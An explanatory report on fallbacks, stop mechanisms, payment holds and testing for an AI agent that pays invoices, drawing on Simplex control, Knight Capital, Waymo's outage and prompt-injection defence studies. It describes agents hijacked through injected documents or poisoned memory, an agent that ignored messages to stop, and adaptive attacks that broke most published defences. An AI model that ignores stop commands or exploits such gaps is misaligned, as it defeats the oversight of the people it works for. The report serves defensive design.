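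A safe state is a condition the system can enter and remain in without causing harm. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) worked with a small rover and a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. The rover, which drives along a corridor, is safe once it stops. The pendulum falls over as soon as the motor stops correcting it, so it has no safe state in which the controller does nothing.

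Designers can identify a safe state by asking what would happen if the system froze now and stayed frozen for an hour, a day or a month. If the invoice agent froze, nobody would notice for the first hour. Some payments would be late within days, and after a month suppliers might stop delivering. The company can therefore stop the agent safely, but only for a limited time.

Whether it is safe to stop can change in the middle of a job. An agent that freezes halfway through updating a group of servers may leave them running two incompatible versions of a program. A system may also have to keep running to reach a safe state. A driverless car would block the road if it stopped in its lane, so it has to keep driving until it reaches a parking space.

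### The Simplex design

If freezing the system would do harm, a simpler controller can take over. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement, now called Simplex, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

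In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort lists, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that hasn't. The fast program runs first, and it can rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A simple check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

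A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover the system afterwards:

1. Before launch, engineers calculate the recoverable region, which is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can bring the system back to safety.
2. During operation, the capable but unproven controller proposes each command.
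3. A switch predicts what condition the command would leave the system in.
4. If that condition is inside the recoverable region, the command goes ahead.
5. If it is outside, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
6. The capable controller regains control once the system is well inside the region.

Nesti and colleagues applied this to the pendulum, with a neural network as the capable controller. Their switch measures the angles and speeds of the arm and the pendulum, which form a list of four numbers, x. It then calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where P is a table of weights worked out in advance. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced, and the simple controller can recover the pendulum whenever the index is below 1. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands back control when it falls below 0.1, a gap that prevents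 the two controllers from rapidly alternating. When the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push, the network drove it towards a fall, and the simple controller recovered it.

Their switch skips the third step and checks only the pendulum's current condition. The researchers acknowledge that a single bad command could therefore make the pendulum unrecoverable, although this never happened in their experiments.

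According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and that the simple controller works correctly and always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues isolated the neural network in its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with no direct access to the pendulum's motor.

The simple controller does not have to do everything the capable one can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but whether it can carry them out depends on the safety mechanism.

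### Run-time assurance in aviation

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was developed. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which Sha describes as simple, reliable and well understood after more than 25 years of use. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

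Aviation engineers call this kind of supervision run-time assurance, and it can apply to pilots as well as software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes ground-collision avoidance systems, which are especially important for the F-16 fighter because hitting the ground is the leading cause of death among its pilots. These systems compare the aircraft's path with the terrain. If they predict a crash, they roll the wings level and pull the aircraft up.

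Singletary and colleagues' own system, Guardrails, intervenes more gradually. It calculates how close the aircraft is to the edge of its recoverable region, and mixes more of a backup manoeuvre's commands into the pilot's as the aircraft nears that edge. The researchers tested it on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, location and acceleration every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Because the pilot was human, the flights are only indirect evidence of how well Guardrails would supervise an AI. Mixing commands would not help the invoice company, because paying half of a fraudulent invoice would still lose it money.

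### A recent test with a learned controller

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Simplex to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. The robot had two simple controllers, one that could recover from a wider range of positions and one that usually recovered faster, so the switch could start with the first and change to the second.

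The researchers first ran 4,000 simulations in which the main controller steered the wrong way for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path. These simulations used the same equations of motion as the safety calculations, and the switch looked ahead by one control step, or 0.05 seconds.

The researchers then added wheel slip and noisy sensors. With the same look-ahead, the robot strayed as far as 3.3 metres on a circular path. It still exceeded the one-metre limit with a look-ahead of 0.25 seconds, but stayed within 0.81 metres with 0.5 seconds. A longer look-ahead reduced the deviation further, but made the switch interrupt the main controller sooner than necessary.

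On a physical robot, the design also successfully supervised a neural controller trained to imitate driving examples. The switch took at most 4.13 milliseconds to decide, less than a tenth of a control step. The mathematical guarantee depended on the accuracy of a simplified model, and the researchers needed more realistic tests to find a safe look-ahead.

### A simple fallback for paying invoices

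The invoice company can use the structure of Simplex but not its mathematics, because nobody has equations for how a language model will behave. For payments, the recoverable region is any situation in which the company can still cancel every false one. If the agent emails a confidential price to a competitor, the company is outside the recoverable region. No fallback can undo the disclosure, so the company has to prevent such actions.

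The company's simple controller could be a clerk who types the order number and total from each invoice into the payment service, which would apply its usual checks and pay the exact matches. If each invoice takes two minutes, and 180 of the 200 daily invoices are straightforward, one clerk can enter those in six hours. The other 20 would wait. These figures, like the company's others, are illustrative. This fallback does less than the agent but keeps most suppliers paid and does not depend on a language model.

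The fallback still depends on the payment service and the supplier register. If either fails, the agent and its fallback fail together, so the company also needs a way to make a few urgent payments directly through the bank, with two people approving each one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fallback is useless if nothing triggers it. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its automated trading system, which was ordinary software rather than AI, kept sending faulty orders while staff looked for the cause. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings on the failure in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

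To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's engineers wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

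When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, a function that had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had also sold about $3.15 billion of stock by mistake. Its final loss was roughly $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

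Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted trades then accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, issued no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

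Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technicians tried to fix the fault while trading continued. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. The SEC found that the firm had kept that exact problem from recurring without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

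An automatic limit on Knight's total exposure could have stopped the trading without anyone needing to understand the fault. The invoice company's hourly payment ceiling works the same way.

### Who may stop the agent, and how

Like the automated checkers, any clerk or manager at the invoice company should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval. Restarting it should require two people, at least one of whom has examined why it stopped. Nesti and colleagues' rover follows a similar rule. It stops by itself if an obstacle comes too close, but a person must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

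The stop should act on the payment service rather than rely on a message to the agent, because a compromised or confused agent may ignore the message, as one did when it kept deleting a researcher's email. The service should also be able to stop the agent automatically. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend triggers that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly.

The company then revokes the agent's credentials in order of the harm they could do:

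1. The payment service stops accepting the agent's requests and freezes all unsent payments.
2. The company withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox, purchase orders and other records.
3. It replaces any other password or token the agent could have read, including forgotten ones like the token at PocketOS.

An attacker can do a lot with a credential even if it expires after ten minutes, so the payment service should check on every request whether the company has revoked the credential. The company should keep its own login to the bank working so that its staff can see which payments have gone through. It should also save the agent's logs and memory before clearing anything, so that investigators can work out what happened.

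Every payment in progress then needs a decision.

| Where the work stands | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The agent has requested a payment, but nobody has approved it | Rejects the request and has a clerk process the invoice again |
| The payment has approval but has not gone to the bank | Freezes it until a clerk cancels or releases it |
| The payment has gone to the bank, but no confirmation has arrived | Asks the bank what happened before sending anything again |
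| The bank has confirmed the payment | Checks it, and asks the bank to recall it if it is false |
| Someone has recently changed a supplier's bank details | Calls the supplier on an older number before paying again |

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. The invoice company could rehearse by having a manager plant several suspicious but harmless payments to another account the company owns. It should measure the time from when the first payment enters the system until the system stops, so that the result includes the time taken to detect the problem. The company can then use this time instead of an estimate in its worst-case loss calculation. Some rehearsals should take place when the person who knows the procedure best is away.

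### Using a hold to gain time

The company can have the payment service hold each approved payment for 30 minutes before sending it to the bank. During that time, a clerk can cancel the payment without the bank's help.

Suppose an attacker takes control of the agent at 10:00 and immediately submits ten payments of $20,000, reaching the hourly ceiling of $200,000. Without a hold, the money is gone by 10:01. With a 30-minute hold, the company loses nothing if it freezes the payments before 10:30, but loses all $200,000 if it takes 35 minutes. If a rehearsal shows that stopping the agent takes 50 minutes, the company needs a longer hold or a faster way to detect attacks.

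At the normal rate of $50,000 an hour, about $25,000 is on hold at any time. An automatic alarm that freezes all payments once the total on hold passes $100,000 would stop this attack within a minute. It would not catch a single false invoice for $2,000, which looks like any other payment, so a hold protects against small frauds only if someone or something checks the payments during the 30 minutes.

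The hold should count only the minutes when staff are at work. If the office closes at 5 p.m. and opens at 9 a.m., a payment approved at 4:45 p.m. should go out at 9:15 the next morning. Otherwise an attacker could submit payments just after everyone leaves. The agent should have no way to shorten the hold, even for an invoice marked urgent.

### Returning to a known-good version

After stopping the agent, the company may want to restore an earlier version that worked. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping versions for this purpose. For an AI agent, a version includes the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and anything it has stored in memory. If the company restores the old instructions but keeps memory that contains false information planted by an attacker, the attack may resume.

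Knight's technicians rolled back too quickly, returning to older software while the system was running and without knowing what that software would do with the new orders. To avoid the same mistake, the invoice company should stop the agent first, restore the earlier version in a test environment, and run it on recent invoices before letting it pay anyone. It should also confirm in advance that its model provider will keep the old model available.

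Restoring the agent does not reverse what it did. The company also needs dated copies of records such as the supplier register, stored where the agent cannot reach them, to avoid losing recent backups along with the live data, as PocketOS did. It should keep older copies as well as the latest one, because if a fraudster changed a supplier's bank details nine days ago, yesterday's backup contains the fraudster's bank details.

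### When everything needs help at once

A fallback that works for one failure at a time may not work when many happen together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and described videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

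Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask for remote confirmation before proceeding. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, and requests for confirmation spiked. The resulting backlog left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion.

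Waymo had introduced these requests out of caution when its service was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, the company paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo's account does not include how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot tell how far the requests exceeded the company's capacity to respond.

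The requests for help all had the same cause, much as redundant models can fail on the same input. The invoice company could make the same planning mistake. If 20 of its 200 daily invoices normally need a clerk, each for unrelated reasons, the number will hardly ever exceed 35. At ten minutes each, one clerk can handle 35 invoices in under six hours. But if the purchase-order database fails, all 200 will need help, which would take one clerk more than 33 hours.

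The payment service could detect that the database is down, hold every invoice that is not yet due, and send clerks only the urgent ones. This would avoid the waste of hiring four more clerks for a rare event. Once the database is back, the company can resume in batches, as Waymo did, so that the backlog does not overwhelm the clerks or set off the alarm on held payments.

### Keeping people able to take over

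Many fallbacks end with a person doing the work by hand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, covers AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water-treatment plants. It recommends that operators make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that they set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet safety or performance requirements, and define a known good state so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup.

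The agencies want organisations to include plans for bypassing or replacing the AI in their existing safety and emergency procedures. They advise limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

A manual fallback can deteriorate without anyone noticing. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has also missed. They recommend clear written procedures and training in checking the AI's output against other sources, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or the operator's own senses. They give reasons for these recommendations but no measurements of how quickly skills fade.

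At the invoice company, clerks who see only the difficult cases may forget how to process a routine invoice, and new clerks may never learn. Each clerk could enter ten invoices by hand every week, which would take about 20 minutes and also help check the agent's work. Once or twice a year, the company could switch the agent off for a day without warning to test whether one clerk can enter 180 invoices in six hours and whether anyone still has the password for the bank's website.

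## Balancing protection against speed, cost and ease of use

Practising manual entry takes each clerk at the invoice company about 20 minutes a week. Checkers, approvals and holds are more burdensome, and a company that combines them has to consider their total effect on delays, wrongful refusals and upkeep.

### How delays and wrongful refusals add up

Running checks in parallel instead of one after another cuts the total delay to that of the slowest check. If three checks take 2, 5 and 20 seconds, approving a payment takes 27 seconds in sequence and 20 in parallel. Parallel checks use more computing, because the company runs the slowest check even when the quickest would have been enough to refuse the payment.

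Speeding up a step is worthwhile only if it accounts for much of the total time. SEL, which makes protective relays for power lines, calculates the total time to clear a fault by adding the relay's operating time, any communication delay, and the time the circuit breaker takes to clear the fault. According to T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech*, one such relay scheme operated in 1.56 milliseconds, but the fault lasted 24.36 milliseconds, mostly because the breaker had to open, so a faster relay would have made almost no difference. Similarly, saving seven seconds on automated checks achieves little if a payment then waits an hour for a clerk.

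Wrongful refusals accumulate too. Suppose a payment must pass five checks, and each independently refuses 1% of legitimate payments by mistake:

share wrongly refused = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

That is about 10 of the 200 daily invoices, and clerks would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day sorting them out, at ten minutes each. If all five checks made their mistakes on the same invoices, only 1% would be held up. Diverse checkers therefore catch more fraud but also hold up more honest payments.

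One remedy is to have a slower check review whatever a quick one refuses, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic found that the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and that adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. However, the slower check also overruled some correct refusals, so the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

With a 0.4% error rate, an agent that takes 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors are independent. Claude Code lets the agent look for a safer way to continue, so a mistake usually leads to one retry. Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Retries are riskier at the invoice company, because an attacker who controls the agent could keep trying until a payment gets through. The payment service should send refused payments to a clerk instead.

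### Matching protections to the time available

NIST's security guidelines for electricity grids allow a delay of at most 4 milliseconds for protective relays, seconds for substation data, and minutes for monitoring less critical equipment. Even the unprotected agent in Li and colleagues' timing test took more than 1,500 times the relay limit to finish a task. A single model response would be quicker, but both it and a person's response would still be far too slow for a relay. A model could instead suggest relay settings in advance for engineers to test. Redundancy is possible at this speed if it is automatic, and SEL notes that some wide-area protection systems use two-out-of-three voting.

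Share trading is nearly as demanding. Knight Capital's faulty system made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a check that outgoing orders matched those entered.

When there are minutes to respond, a person may need most of them to work out what is wrong. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop within about 30 minutes, and to need no human help for about the first 30 minutes. Operators may start a safety system but should not be able to cancel a correct automatic action. ONR accepts that simpler sites may justify a different period.

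The invoice company can likewise compare how fast harm occurs with how long a clerk needs to diagnose it. The payment service has to enforce the hourly ceiling automatically, because an attacker could reach that ceiling before a clerk noticed the attack.

The time the bank allows depends on the type of payment. EU rules require instant euro payments to reach the payee within 10 seconds of initiation, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. In the UK, most payments must arrive by the end of the next business day, according to RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 IA*, an opinion from the committee that reviews the government's regulatory assessments. British banks may also delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, as the financial regulator, the FCA, explains in *Guidance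 for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

The ten-second limit on instant payments starts only when the payer sends the money, so the company can take as long as it likes over checks beforehand. One such check is the European service, described by the ECB, that tells payers whether the payee's name matches the account.

A supply contract can commit a company to years of payments. Negotiating one usually takes days or weeks, which leaves time for a lawyer and a second approver to review it.

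| Time available | Example | Protections that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnecting a faulty power line | Dedicated hardware with pre-approved settings, and voting among relays |
| Seconds | Sending a share order or an instant payment | Ordinary code that checks limits, accounts and totals |
| Minutes to hours | Releasing a supplier payment from a hold | The same code, models from different families, and a clerk |
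| Days | Signing a contract or changing bank details | Two people, independent evidence and legal advice |

### Three designs of the invoice agent

In the open design, the company would give one agent direct access to the bank and let it handle everything. In the capped design, the agent would instead send its requests to the payment service, which pays only registered accounts, up to $50,000 at a time and $200,000 in any 60 minutes. The checked design adds two checkers from different model families, both of which must approve, and requires a clerk's approval above $20,000.

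The comparison uses these illustrative assumptions:

- The company handles 200 invoices a day, 250 days a year, and three a day exceed $20,000.
- In the open design, the bank accepts ten payments a minute of up to $250,000 each. The company takes 30 minutes to stop an attack in any design.
- An invoice takes 6 seconds in the open design and 10 in the capped design, roughly what Li and colleagues measured without protection and with ToolFence. The checkers run in parallel, and the slower one takes 20 seconds.
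- The open agent refuses nothing. The restricted agents pass 20 unusual invoices a day to a clerk. The payment service and each checker independently refuse 1% of the other 180 by mistake.
- A clerk costs $40 an hour, spends ten minutes on each unusual, refused or large invoice, and clears the queue twice a day.
- Each model costs 5 cents per invoice. Upkeep costs $20,000 a year for the payment service and $10,000 for each checker. The agent's own upkeep is the same in every design, so the comparison leaves it out.
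- One invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, for an average of $2,000. The payment service stops 60% of these, and the checkers and clerk stop 70% of the rest.

| | Open | Capped | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss in 30 minutes | $75 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Usual delay | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Delay if a clerk is needed | No clerk involved | Up to half a day | Up to half a day |
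| Legitimate invoices wrongly refused | None | About 2 a day | About 5 a day |
| Staff time | None | 3 hours 40 minutes a day | 4 hours 45 minutes a day |
| Running cost, including staff | $2,500 a year | $59,000 a year | $95,000 a year |
| Fraudulent invoices paid | 25 a year ($50,000) | 10 a year ($20,000) | 3 a year ($6,000) |

The checkers do not lower the worst-case loss, because it assumes an attacker who gets past them. It also assumes that the attacker has a registered account and can satisfy the checks on records, but cannot alter the payment service.

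The capped design costs $56,500 a year more than the open one and prevents $30,000 of ordinary fraud. The remaining $26,500 is worth paying if the yearly chance of a complete takeover is above about one in 2,800. That threshold assumes the account that pays suppliers holds $75 million, which is true of few companies. With $2 million in the account, the chance would have to be above about 1.5%, which is still plausible for an agent that reads strangers' documents all day.

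The checked design costs another $36,000 and prevents another $14,000 of fraud, so it is worth adopting in full only if fraud is more than two and a half times as common or as large as assumed here. But the clerk's approval of large payments accounts for only $5,000 of the extra cost, so the company could start with that approval and add checkers if tests on past invoices justify them. A real company would have to use its own figures, and the fraud rate is especially uncertain, because fraudsters who discover that an agent pays almost anything will send it more invoices.

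### What restrictions do to flexibility

Most of the staff time in the capped design goes to the 20 unusual invoices that the agent may no longer handle. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill sent from a certain email address. The payment rule in CaMeL's AgentDojo tests accepts a recipient only if the user named it, so it would reject an account taken from a genuine invoice. But the rule does not restrict where the amount comes from, so if the user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers, a false price on a web page could inflate the payment.

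A system can recover some flexibility by granting extra permissions during a task. When Li and colleagues removed this feature from ToolFence on one benchmark, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% achieved with no defence. The share of successful attacks barely changed, falling from 5.1% to 4.8%, so the feature had added little risk on that benchmark. On AgentLAB, however, attackers exploited overly broad permissions.

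Temporary permissions can also be awkward for recurring work. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from incoming mail. Software can renew these permissions under a standing rule, which works for the invoice agent because its task hardly changes.

Diverse checkers make updates more work. If the company raises its limit on freight charges from 5% to 8% of an order, someone has to change the payment service and both checkers, then test all three. A checker that still applies the old limit will reject legitimate invoices. If each model needs replacing twice a year, the design with checkers requires six rounds of testing a year instead of two.

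Careful change control can delay security fixes. If every change needs a week of testing and two signatures, attackers have a week to exploit a flaw the company already knows about. The company could let one person tighten a rule immediately, for example by lowering a payment cap, and have a colleague review the change afterwards, because tightening a rule can at worst delay legitimate payments. Loosening a rule should still go through the full process. Software patches also need testing, even when urgent, because they can introduce new flaws. The company could stop the agent during that testing and have clerks enter invoices by hand.

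### Emergency access

The rules will occasionally block a payment that cannot wait. For example, the purchase-order database might fail on the day the electricity supplier is due to cut off the warehouse's power. Hospitals face the same problem with patient records and often provide "break-glass" access. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, a clinician can override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later. NIST's grid guidelines suggest that organisations consider an audited manual override and emergency accounts that expire after a set time.

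Such access offers little protection once it becomes routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the exception mechanism too often and too widely for it to be exceptional. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised their own access, opening roughly half of 100,000 patient records. Nobody could review that many cases carefully, and a snooper's access would be hard to tell apart from other users' access.

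At the invoice company, two people together could open emergency access for one payment of up to $20,000 to a registered account. The access would expire after an hour, and the payment would still count towards the hourly ceiling. The payment service would alert a manager who had not taken part, and that manager would review the payment the next working day. The agent should have no way to request emergency access. If clerks need it more than once or twice a month, the company should fix whatever keeps causing the emergencies.

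### How people get around controls

Many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites research that documented 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. For example, staff stuck patients' barcodes on computer carts and carried already scanned medicines for several patients. Scanning a barcode on the cart checks the medicine against that barcode but doesn't confirm that the nurse is beside the right patient, so the record would look correct even if the patient got the wrong medicine.

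Lack of time is a common cause of workarounds. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes cases of nurses skipping wristband checks because of the time they took. Another review, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, reports that queues at medicine cabinets could lead nurses to use the override function, which bypasses the pharmacist's check. It also mentions confusion about when overrides were allowed. This research is better evidence that workarounds are common than of how much harm they cause.

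Programmers have responded similarly to AI agents' permission prompts. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve commands in advance, many of them broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

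At the invoice company, a purchasing manager who is tired of refusals might create a $100,000 order for "sundries". Almost any invoice from that supplier would then match the order, so the payment service would approve it. Clerks might also split a large invoice to stay below $20,000, or share passwords so that one person can give both approvals. None of these workarounds would appear as errors in the logs.

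The company should therefore search for vague orders, clusters of payments just below a limit, and pairs of approvals made from the same computer. It should also ask staff why they use the workaround, since the check may be too slow or refuse too much. A check that would catch 90% of frauds catches only 45% if staff bypass it for half of all payments, so one that catches 60% and is never bypassed would be better. The gap is even larger if fraudsters learn which payments skip the check.

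### Whether containment should come before efficiency

The six agencies' preference for containment is most persuasive when an action cannot be undone. The company can apologise for a late payment and cover the supplier's costs, but it may never recover stolen money. Raising a limit later is also easier than withdrawing authority that other teams and agents rely on.

Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents cannot be perfectly secure, and that developers should improve security while preserving most of the agents' usefulness. They point out that companies still employ human assistants, who also fall for phishing emails. On this view, a defence is worthwhile if it defeats easy attacks and makes the rest require substantial resources.

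Caution can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. When the FCA consulted on payment delays, some respondents worried about legitimate payments. A shop might, for example, assume that a delayed sale has been cancelled and keep the goods. A bank that delays a payment must cover the interest and charges the customer directly incurs, but the customer bears wider losses, such as a missed investment. Caution can slow work down too. Anthropic found that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

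In some systems, refusing to act is dangerous. NIST treats availability as the most important security objective for a reliable power grid, and its guidelines require operations to continue as far as possible during an attack. A security control that blocked every unfamiliar command could cause a blackout.

People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Xiang and colleagues write about general-purpose agents with full autonomy and exclude those with predefined workflows. The case for containment is strong for the invoice agent because it does one repetitive job and a mistaken refusal usually takes ten minutes of a clerk's time.

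## Testing whether the protections work

A company that gives up speed and flexibility for protection should check that the protections work. ASD's ACSC and its partners think reliable validation is nearly impossible for AI agents, because existing evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. But many of the invoice company's protections are ordinary code or office procedures, which it can test without predicting what the model will do.

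### The order of work

The company starts by writing down each claim it wants to prove, in a form that a test could contradict. For example, "the payment service refuses every payment to an account outside the supplier register" would be disproved by a single payment to such an account, whereas "the agent is secure" is too vague to test.

It then tests each layer alone, in a copy of the system with the other layers switched off, because one layer can hide the failure of another. If the payment service blocks every forged invoice, nobody will notice that a checker approves them all.

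The company then tests the whole system, because layers that work separately can fail when combined. A checker that takes 20 seconds in its own test may miss its deadline when 200 invoices arrive at once. After launch, the company monitors the system and repeats the relevant tests whenever a model, tool or permission changes.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the agent handles n invoices without a wrong payment. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the invoices are independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

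(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the company therefore needs about 30,000 payments without a failure, or 150 working days at 200 a day. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 47,400 payments, or 237 days. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, the company would make a wrong payment every 50 working days on average.

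The calculation depends on someone checking every payment, since an error that nobody notices gets counted as a success. It also treats the invoices as independent. If most of them come from 40 suppliers who never change their layouts, 30,000 invoices provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones would.

The system also has to stay the same throughout the trial. If the company replaces its model twice a year, as in the earlier comparison of designs, only about 125 working days pass between replacements, so it would never finish a 150-day trial. It can instead run each new model on 30,000 past invoices with known answers, without sending any money, which takes about three and a half days at ten seconds per invoice. The company can't use past invoices to test how the model handles a kind it has never received, so it still needs to watch the first weeks of live use closely.

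A good result on ordinary invoices is also weak evidence about fraud. At the illustrative rate of one fraud in 2,000, the 30,000 invoices would include only about 15 frauds. If the system stopped all 15, the company could be 95% confident only that the system misses fewer than 18% of such frauds. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 frauds, or 12 years of invoices, so the company has to make its own forgeries for the test.

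### Attackers who adapt

Even testing with hundreds of forgeries cannot show how the system would perform against a determined fraudster, who will look for a case the testers missed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked the model's answers before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/n rule, fewer than one attack in 5,000 would succeed, but only if later attacks came from the same source. Someone who found a single working attack could repeat it, and the success rate might then be close to 100%.

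In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of the original tests had used a fixed list of known attacks, so they showed little about how well the defences would resist attacks that weren't on the list.

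Later work has also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate, averaged across several defences on one small model, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models largely resist the attacks in older fixed tests, but none of the seven models tested was fully robust to adaptive attacks with outside defences switched off. The most robust model withstood every attack by three weaker attackers within 150 tries, but the strongest attacker sometimes succeeded, and did so more often when given about twice as many tries. The attackers were trying to trigger harmless actions, which a model may resist less than obviously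 harmful ones, but the results still show that a perfect score may only mean that the attacker used in the test was weak.

Defences that enforce limits outside the model have faced less of this testing. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that the evidence for CaMeL and similar systems comes mostly from fixed attacks. They ran a small adaptive test on one such system, Progent, which checks each tool request against written rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the fixed ones. The researchers call the result a single small-scale data point.

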